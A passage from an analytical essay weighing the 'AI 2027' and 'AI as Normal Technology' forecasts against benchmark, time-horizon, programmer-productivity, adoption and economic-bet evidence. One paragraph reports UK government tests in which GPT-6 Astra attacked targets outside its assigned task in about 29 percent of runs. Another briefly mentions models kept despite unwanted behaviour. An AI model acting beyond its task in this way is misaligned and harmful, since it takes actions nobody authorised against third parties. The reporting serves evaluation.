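Narayanan and Kapoor saw signs of the same delay in early figures on AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They also distrust benchmarks. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models recall well. Legal filings that require judgement matter more to the profession, but they have no answer key.

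### What they dispute and what they share

The two groups disagree most about what happens after AI becomes good at AI research.

| Question | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| What follows once AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Limits outside the laboratory still hold |
| How soon does AI transform society? | Probably within a decade | Over several decades |
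| Can AI far exceed people at nearly everything? | Yes, soon after it automates research | No, if people can use AI tools too |
| What work is left for people? | Eventually very little that AI can't do better | Many jobs for at least fifty years, more and more of them supervising AI |
| How can people keep powerful AI safe? | They must give it the right goals | They can monitor it and restrict its access |

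In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published a joint statement, organised by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, some of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. The five agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that it will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all.

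The two teams shared some expectations that are easy to check. They thought it possible that AI would match the best humans on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. None of them would be very surprised if AI still sometimes failed at simple requests, such as booking a flight to Paris, at the end of 2029. They expected the world of early 2029 to look much like 2025, with most people still in work and AI still unable to discover new science independently. They also wanted outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments to watch for any company that automated its research in secret.

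Both groups expect high benchmark scores, unreliable agents and slow adoption for now, so the forecasts are hard to tell apart before about 2029.

### Objections and replies

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the reply from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the boldest determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs months of meetings to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used it for clinical decisions, a figure that Alexander, who is a doctor, finds plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The study and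 the survey cannot have measured the same thing, and neither shows how often an answer changed a patient's treatment.

AI Futures also rejected the lesson of the self-driving car. It argued that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so driving itself can't require two decades of practice. Self-driving cars took that long because AI learned inefficiently, and future AI may not. This is a good argument about learning, but a weaker one about proving that a car is safe. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road, so even a car that learned quickly would have to cover an enormous distance before anyone knew it was safer than a human driver.

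The most damaging objection is that the adopters who matter most in the AI 2027 scenario are the AI laboratories, which face little regulation and know their own tools better than anyone. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes an intelligence explosion that takes place in data centres while the world outside is largely unchanged. Hospitals and law firms could adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect without delaying that explosion.

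Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. A laboratory full of brilliant AI systems would still have to test a drug on patients. They therefore don't regard self-improving AI as the central question, though they admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives. They repeated the argument to readers who had come round to their view after the disappointing release of GPT-5, because AI's effects can be slow even if the models improve quickly.

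Their reply is more convincing about AI's benefits than about its dangers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of the labour market but not their view of risk. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in May 2026 that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They want governments to strengthen society's defences instead of restricting what companies can release. Whether that is enough depends on how fast defenders can act, and many of them work in the slow organisations that Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

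The groups also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human experts are already close to the best possible performance at both tasks. AI Futures replied that the best performance so far always looks unbeatable until someone beats it.

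The persuasion experiments described earlier are some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, though they don't refute it. AI did better than elite debaters and professional canvassers, but the participants it asked for money could give away only a £1 bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a test with a £20 bonus because participants had too little at stake. But they also wrote that speed gives machines a decisive advantage in few areas besides chess. Persuasion by text seems to be one of those few, since the AI's lead over the coached debaters depended on writing more and faster than they could.

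AI Futures complained that it could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to name a date by which transformative AI would become likely. They answered that 2027 would look much like 2025 and that detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. This position is consistent, but it protects their forecast from being proved wrong for a long time. Kokotajlo and his colleagues took a bigger risk by giving numbers for 2026.

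### Longer tasks and harder tests

The scenario relies heavily on METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has each model try the same tasks, and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

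METR's tasks have become too short to measure the best models, and METR warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. In March 2026 it also corrected a mistake in its method that had inflated recent results by up to 20 percent. Estimates of the doubling time range from 89 days, in METR's January figures for the period since 2024, to about four months in later analyses. All of these estimates are based on well-defined software tasks, which are easier to automate than most office work.

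Even the fast trend is slower than the scenario. "AI 2027" said that if the trend kept speeding up, AI would by March 2027 have an 80 percent chance of success on software tasks that take a person years. If the horizon doubles every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, it will reach 128 hours, or about three working weeks, by March 2027, and a working year of 2,000 hours in the summer of 2028. Those horizons are also for a 50 percent success rate, which is easier to achieve than 80 percent, although the true starting point may have been higher than 16 hours.

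Lifland and Kokotajlo reached a similar verdict in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By the time of the joint statement, Kokotajlo had moved his median for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, Lifland his from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen his from 2031 to 2033. Kokotajlo and Lifland then brought their dates closer in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, written with Halstead, because time horizons had grown faster. Good forecasters should make such revisions, but three changes of direction or speed in a year suggest that nobody should rely heavily on the exact dates.

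"AI 2027" predicted at least one development too late. AI Futures points out that the American defence department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in mid-2025, more than a year before the department starts spending on that scale in the scenario.

Benchmark scores have risen extremely quickly. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's puzzles, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 percent. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives 62.7 percent for Astra in the standard setup, and 99.9 percent with features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best score rose from about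 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch replaced the original set in between after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems.

These results are strong evidence against the expectation that AI's abilities would level off in 2025. They do not favour Kokotajlo over Narayanan, because both had said that existing benchmarks might soon be exhausted. Problems with a third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about what such scores mean. The benchmark tests whether models can repair real software, and companies long used it to advertise their coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that models had seen some of the problems in training. It had also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct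 solutions.

Both groups may have been too cautious about scientific discovery. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include computer-checked proofs, though OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors. If the main results hold up, AI will have made new discoveries years before the joint statement expected, at least in mathematics. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, mathematics is the science best suited to AI, because a proof needs no laboratory, patients or permission.

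### Whether progress feeds on itself

The laboratories report that AI now does much of their work. In Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger calls recursive self-improvement, in the broadest sense, "a present phenomenon". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May. A later Anthropic post says that by August Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

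Early in the scenario, one would expect a jump of that size in six months. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the share of work that AI does is a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. In the scenario, for example, OpenBrain automates all its coding and still gets only a fourfold gain. Trials of how much AI helps programmers have had mixed results.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. This met the September target set by OpenAI's chief scientist. However, a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

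In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues ran an independent test, giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two research papers that had not yet appeared. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they match the scenario's assumption that AI will master coding before it learns which experiments are worth doing.

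If AI were already greatly speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster than before. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the best model's score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose by 17 points, or about 16 a year. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam also interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

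The steady index is good evidence that no explosion had begun by September 2026, but the scenario didn't include one by then either. A multiplier of 1.5 on the algorithmic half of progress would speed up overall progress by only 25 percent, so the index would rise by about 19 points a year instead of 15. Over eight months the difference is two or three points, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between releases. At the scenario's pace for June 2027, the index would rise by about 75 points a year, if it keeps rising in step with progress. The best score would then rise as much in three months as it did between GPT-5 and Astra. If the index were still rising by 15 points a year in 2028, after the laboratories had handed most of their research to AI, that would be strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast.

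### Agents that usually work

A 50 percent time horizon is weak evidence of whether anyone can rely on an agent. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point in a task, and completes half of all tasks that take a person 16 hours. It would complete 80 percent of tasks that take about five hours, but its success rate would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take about 14 minutes. Real agents do not fail this evenly, but the example shows why a system that amazes researchers can still be too unreliable for an airline to use.

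In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested 14 models for several qualities that don't show up in an average score: whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, copes with small changes in the instructions, and can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and how much damage its failures do. Newer models were much more capable but only slightly more reliable. This supports the essay's claim of a gap between capability and reliability, although two of the researchers had made that claim before they tested it.

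The UK's AI Security Institute found in a simulated test that one kind of reliability had become worse, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). With OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since a weaker model can attempt an attack and fail.

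Kapoor and Narayanan accept that agents are improving. In May 2026 Google said that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues noted that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released the prompt or the code, or checked whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems online. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They want independent researchers to run such trials, because a benchmark for projects of this length would cost too much.

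OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits both forecasts. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that companies will hold back AI they can't control, because customers won't pay for it. "AI 2027" predicts that models will develop unwanted behaviour that training fails to remove, and in its scenario the fictional company OpenBrain continues to use such models for its own research. How OpenAI uses the model internally is therefore better evidence for judging between the forecasts than whether it sells the model.

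### Adoption by firms

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on an unchanged question in the US Census Bureau's survey. At that pace, about six points a year, it would take until around 2036 for 80 percent of firms to use AI, though the spread of a technology often speeds up before it slows down. Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share that reported any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent.

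Narayanan and Kapoor would add that a firm counts as a user even if only one employee occasionally asks a chatbot for help. They report in their guide that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day, although they were the most capable models available. OpenAI raised that share sharply by making ChatGPT choose the model automatically, which suggests that better products can remove some barriers quickly.

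The Census figures match the essay's forecast well, but they are weak evidence against the scenario, which allows for slow adoption until after the intelligence explosion in the data centres. The scenario did predict turmoil for junior programmers by late 2026, and there is some sign of this. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, though they found no widespread loss of jobs.

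At present nobody can tell how much of the delay in adopting AI comes from slow organisations and how much from AI that isn't yet good enough. Testing the two forecasts of adoption against each other would require AI that could clearly do most office work reliably. If firms still took decades to use it, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the causes of the delay as well as the delay itself.

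### What panels of forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the latest answers. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. An expert whose answers matched both expert medians would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent, half of 80.

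As of July 2026, about 1,900 people on the forecasting site Metaculus expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Different definitions explain part of the gap of almost twenty years. The institute requires AI to do better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus questions tend to use narrower tests, because forecasters need an outcome that nobody can dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised a Metaculus question that defined parity with human intelligence by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Members also choose which questions to answer, so those who forecast AI are probably keener on it than a panel of invited experts.

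The wording of a question can change the answers even more. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted only a year before.

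The recent errors of these panels have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that score in July 2025. The institute now says that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

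Kokotajlo's record on the technology is better. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario, "What 2026 looks like", in which he predicted models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say he mostly got the social effects wrong, which he has conceded. His record is a good reason to take his forecasts of what models will do next seriously, but a weaker one to trust his account of how governments, firms and the public will respond.

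## Whether AI makes programmers faster: the METR trial and its successors

Both forecasts of April 2025 depend on how much AI helps people do their work. Programming is a good occupation for measuring this because programmers adopted AI early and online records show who changed which piece of software and when. Even so, researchers' results range from a 19 percent slowdown to almost a doubling of output.

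### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. All regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

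Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI for each task. Because the programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not make AI look faster by splitting the work into smaller pieces. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

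The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 percent, and after the trial they believed it had done so by 20 percent. The programmers actually took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. Sixteen people are a small sample, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer, so AI probably slowed them down, but perhaps only slightly. Among outside experts, the 34 economists predicted a time saving of 39 percent, and the 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38 percent.

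Suppose a programmer has tasks that would take 40 hours without AI. If he matches the average results, he expects to finish them in about 30 hours with AI, but they take almost 48. He still thinks AI cut his time by 20 percent, so he concludes that the tasks would have taken 60 hours without it. He therefore believes AI saved him 12 hours, although it added nearly 8.

This mistake is easy to make because programmers can record how long a task took with AI but can only imagine how long it would have taken without it. Working with AI can also be less tiring, and one participant said that it "felt like less effort". After the trial, 69 percent of the programmers continued to use Cursor. That may have been sensible even for those it slowed down, if they valued easier work more than speed.

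### Why AI slowed them down

The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the changes Cursor's AI proposed, and more than half said they often had to make major corrections to AI code. In the screen recordings the researchers analysed, programmers with access to AI spent about 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output and 4 percent waiting for it. One of them spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the result and did the work himself. Using AI was optional, but people have no reason to stop using a tool they believe is helping them.

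The setting also favoured the humans, because old projects depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, which the programmers had and the AI lacked. For example, a programmer might know that a strange-looking line of code has to stay to handle old data. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of tasks the programmers knew well, though the sample is too small for firm conclusions about such differences.

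In earlier experiments, AI had made programmers faster. In one that Becker and colleagues discuss, people using AI built a very simple web server 56 percent faster, but few professionals do mostly that kind of work. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task and estimated that AI shortened it by about 21 percent, with a wide margin of error. The task was complex, but the engineers had not chosen it from their own projects. Both results are compatible with METR's if AI helps most when programmers are unfamiliar with the code.

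Fortune was right to present METR's result as a challenge to the "dominant narrative" that AI makes workplaces more efficient, since the programmers and both groups of experts had been confident of a gain. But the result does not show that AI fails to help programmers in general, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that later systems might speed up the same people on the same projects. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude 4.

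### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools did better. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers needed 18 percent less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new ones needed 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

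METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing number of programmers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

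Holding back even a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes twenty hours by hand but two with AI. On the full list, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If he leaves out the tenth task, the trial will show no effect.

The new tools also made time harder to measure. Programmers often worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how many hours a task had taken. Some did not finish the tasks they had to do without AI.

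A sceptic can reply that refusing to work without AI proves only that programmers believe it helps, as the first group did while it was slowing them down. The Next Web makes a similar objection and adds that the net effect could be negative if AI creates more faults than it prevents. But the programmers in the first trial were better at ranking tasks than at estimating the overall gain, since AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. The tasks that people withheld from the second trial were therefore probably ones on which AI helps more than average, and METR is right to suspect that it underestimated the gain. These data are not enough to determine how large the true gain was.

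People repeated the results of both trials without their qualifications. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains of posts that cited the second trial as proof of an 18 percent productivity boost. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) recalls the first result being "all over the place", but mentions coming across the February update only months after METR published it.

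### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He measured productivity by pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code that colleagues normally review before adding them to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records on 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

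The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active programmers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But some of this increase might have happened without AI, so He et al. compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. By this method, AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

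Even this figure depends on the statistical method. Two stricter methods, which compare users only with people who had not yet started, estimate gains of about 14 and 18 percent, and neither is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue plausibly that these methods miss much of a gain that grows over time. But since nobody assigned the tools at random, the size of the effect remains uncertain.

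Timing may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Output rose by only about 12 percent when a programmer began to use AI, but roughly doubled after nine months of use, so a short trial would measure only the initial gain. The age of the software mattered too. Output rose by 44 percent in projects that the company had started since 2022, but by 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. METR's programmers had all worked on older projects.

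The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that programmers with a target to meet were not just cutting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, larger pull requests are not necessarily more useful.

The company produced code faster, but with less human review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI tools reviewed 84 percent, up from 19. The share of changes that programmers had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but these records would not show faults that take years to cause trouble.

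He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry, because this company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on its use. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from $42 to $856 per programmer.

### From code to finished software

Pull requests are only a step towards the software that customers buy, so a fuller test has to follow the work through to the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, did this for more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. A comparison within the same year would have been misleading, because some apparent non-users were probably using AI in private.

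The table shows the change after five to seven months. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types, supervised agents write code while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents work alone on an assigned task. A commit is a set of changes that a programmer saves together, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
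|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none of their own | 1.3 times |

The same tools thus raised commits by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Someone could correctly cite the first number to promote AI or the second to belittle it.

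People may adopt a new tool just as they enter a busy period, which would make the tool look better than it is. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying their method to two products without AI. Paid GitHub subscriptions had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23 percent after people adopted Docker, a program for packaging software. Busy periods could therefore explain part of AI's measured effect on commits, but hardly most of it. The data cover only public projects, so they leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves.

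Demirer and colleagues also disagree with He and colleagues about why the gains grow. Among people who adopted Claude Code early, the effect stopped growing for months and then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models mattered more than practice. He and colleagues attribute most of the gain to accumulated use, but admit that they cannot separate its effect from that of the models released in the same months. The difference matters for forecasts because, if the models are responsible, people who start using AI later should get the larger gain much sooner.

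### Why the gain shrinks on the way

Writing code is only one stage in producing software. Somebody also has to decide what to build, check that the code works, fit it into the existing product and release it. If those stages take as long as before, faster coding leads to a queue of unfinished work. At He's company the queue formed at review, where AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer than others to go from first human review to approval.

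Demirer and colleagues describe this with a model in which people at each stage combine the output of the previous stage with their own work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is 0, extra code is useless without extra human work, while if it is 1 or above, unlimited code would lead to unlimited output. They estimate σ at 0.25, close to the first case.

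When σ is below 1, the model limits how much free code can raise output if human work stays the same. Let θ be the initial percentage rise in output at the next stage when the amount of code rises by 1 percent. Output at that stage can grow at most by a factor of (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)). If θ is 0.5 and σ is 0.25, for example, the limit is 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Even an infinite supply of code would then raise output at the next stage by only 26 percent, and output at later stages by less.

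This limit lasts only while people do the later work. He's company had already moved much of its review to AI, and if AI can also test and release software reliably, the bottleneck will move or disappear. The present gap between code and releases is a poor guide to what will happen once AI can do the whole job.

Demand can hold back the gains even after a product is finished. Demirer and colleagues studied the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the download site SourceForge. The supply of new apps has generally grown since mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's and Chrome's stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, has not grown on any of the four, and a larger share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience. The data cannot yet show whether many of the new apps are poor or users need more time to discover the good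 ones.

### What a share of AI-written code means

AI companies prefer to report how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic, for example, gave a figure of more than 80 percent for May 2026. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI's work reached about 90 percent. Such figures show that programmers rely on AI, but the same share can accompany very different productivity gains.

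Suppose a team used to write 100 lines of code a day by hand. If it still does, and AI adds another 400, AI writes 80 percent of the code and the team produces five times as many lines. If the team now produces 100 lines in total and AI writes 80 of them, AI's share is also 80 percent, but output has not changed. The team may be working fewer hours, or it may be spending the time it saved correcting the AI's code.

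Lines of code are also a bad measure of output, because AI tends to write more of them for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, programmers using AI wrote 47 percent more code relative to the time a task was expected to take, even though the tasks took longer with AI. The difference in the amount of code could be due to chance, but it shows how AI could write a large share of the code without saving any time.

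In *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions on GitHub. They estimate that AI wrote 29 percent of new functions (small units of a program) in the programming language Python in the United States. If all of these had been added to what people would have written anyway, output would have risen by 41 percent. The researchers estimate that it rose by 3.6 percent.

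That estimate is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, it describes the end of 2024, before agents became common. But the gap between AI's share of the code and the gain in productivity is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's 80 percent as a fivefold increase in productivity. To show a gain, Anthropic would have to report how much useful work its staff complete and how much a similar team would complete without AI.

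### Judging testimonials

METR's first trial is a reason to doubt programmers' reports that AI speeds them up or slows them down. A programmer who says that AI has doubled his speed may be honest and still be wrong even about whether it saves him time. One who says that AI wastes his time remembers the afternoon he spent repairing its mistakes, but he too has to guess how long the job would have taken without it.

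Testimonials are better evidence about which tasks AI helps with, since METR's programmers had some success at identifying those tasks. They are also useful when they describe something that nobody could do before. An average for experienced programmers would miss the gain at He's company, where managers increased their code output by 86 percent, perhaps because AI made it practical for people who had written little code to contribute again.

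Employers' reports are hard to assess because an employer can correctly count an increase in output and still misinterpret it. A manager who sees twice as many pull requests can't tell whether the company is better off without also knowing how many customers use the new features and how much time staff will later spend on repairs. Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that the gain will usually be smaller on measures closer to what customers use.

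The two most quoted numbers are a 19 percent slowdown and a doubling of pull requests. The slowdown comes from 16 experts working on familiar code with the AI of early 2025, and it is no longer a sensible estimate for programmers in general. The doubling comes from one company where conditions were unusually favourable. The later studies make it likely that AI now helps most programmers produce more code, but they do not show that users get twice as much good software.

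A programmer who wants to measure how much AI speeds up his own work can copy METR's method. He can list his next forty tasks, flip a coin for each to decide whether he may use AI, and record how long each one takes. He would have to include the tasks he dreads doing by hand and be willing to do about half of those without AI.

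## Bets on explosive growth and on a normal economy

People can bet on how fast the economy will grow, even though nobody can run a randomised trial of AI on a whole economy. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill made such a bet with the economist Benjamin Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen joined MacAskill's side, and Andrew Ho joined Moll's. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted output per person in the United States is at least 15 percent above the highest figure from any quarter at least a year earlier.

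The rule about the peak stops a recovery from counting as a boom. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 in a recession and climbed to 104 a year later, it would have grown by almost 16 percent but be only 4 percent above the old peak. At the usual pace of about 2 percent a year, American output per person takes roughly seven years to grow by 15 percent, which is almost the whole length of the bet. It has grown that much in a single year only while the country was arming for the Second World War.

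The target is high enough that MacAskill's side could lose even if Dario Amodei's prediction of 10 to 15 percent annual growth came true, because the bet is on output per person and the population is growing too. But a single year that meets the target is enough to win, even if AI didn't cause the growth.

MacAskill's side staked $60,000 and Moll's side $240,000. If *p* is the chance of the 15 percent jump, MacAskill's side expects to gain 240,000 × *p* and to lose 60,000 × (1 − *p*). The bet breaks even when *p* = 60,000/300,000, or 20 percent, which is called the implied probability. MacAskill's own share was $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. If MacAskill thinks the chance is 30 percent and Moll thinks it is 5 percent, MacAskill expects to gain $5,000 on average and Moll expects to gain $7,500. MacAskill can therefore take the bet without thinking that explosive growth is likely.

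The calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same whoever wins. After a year of 15 percent growth, people would be richer and a dollar would probably matter less to them. If it mattered half as much, the break-even chance would rise from 20 percent to about 33 percent. MacAskill's case is unusual because Moll would pay MacAskill's winnings to a charity that works on AI safety or similar dangers, and nobody knows how useful the donation would be by then.

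The economist Alex Tabarrok is known for calling a bet "a tax on bullshit". In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he judged that neither side was bluffing and said he would side with Moll.

### How Acemoglu gets less than 1 percent

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives the best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect. It calculates the gain in total factor productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving in those tasks. For example, if a task accounts for 5 percent of all spending and its cost falls by a fifth, the economy can produce the same goods with 1 percent fewer resources.

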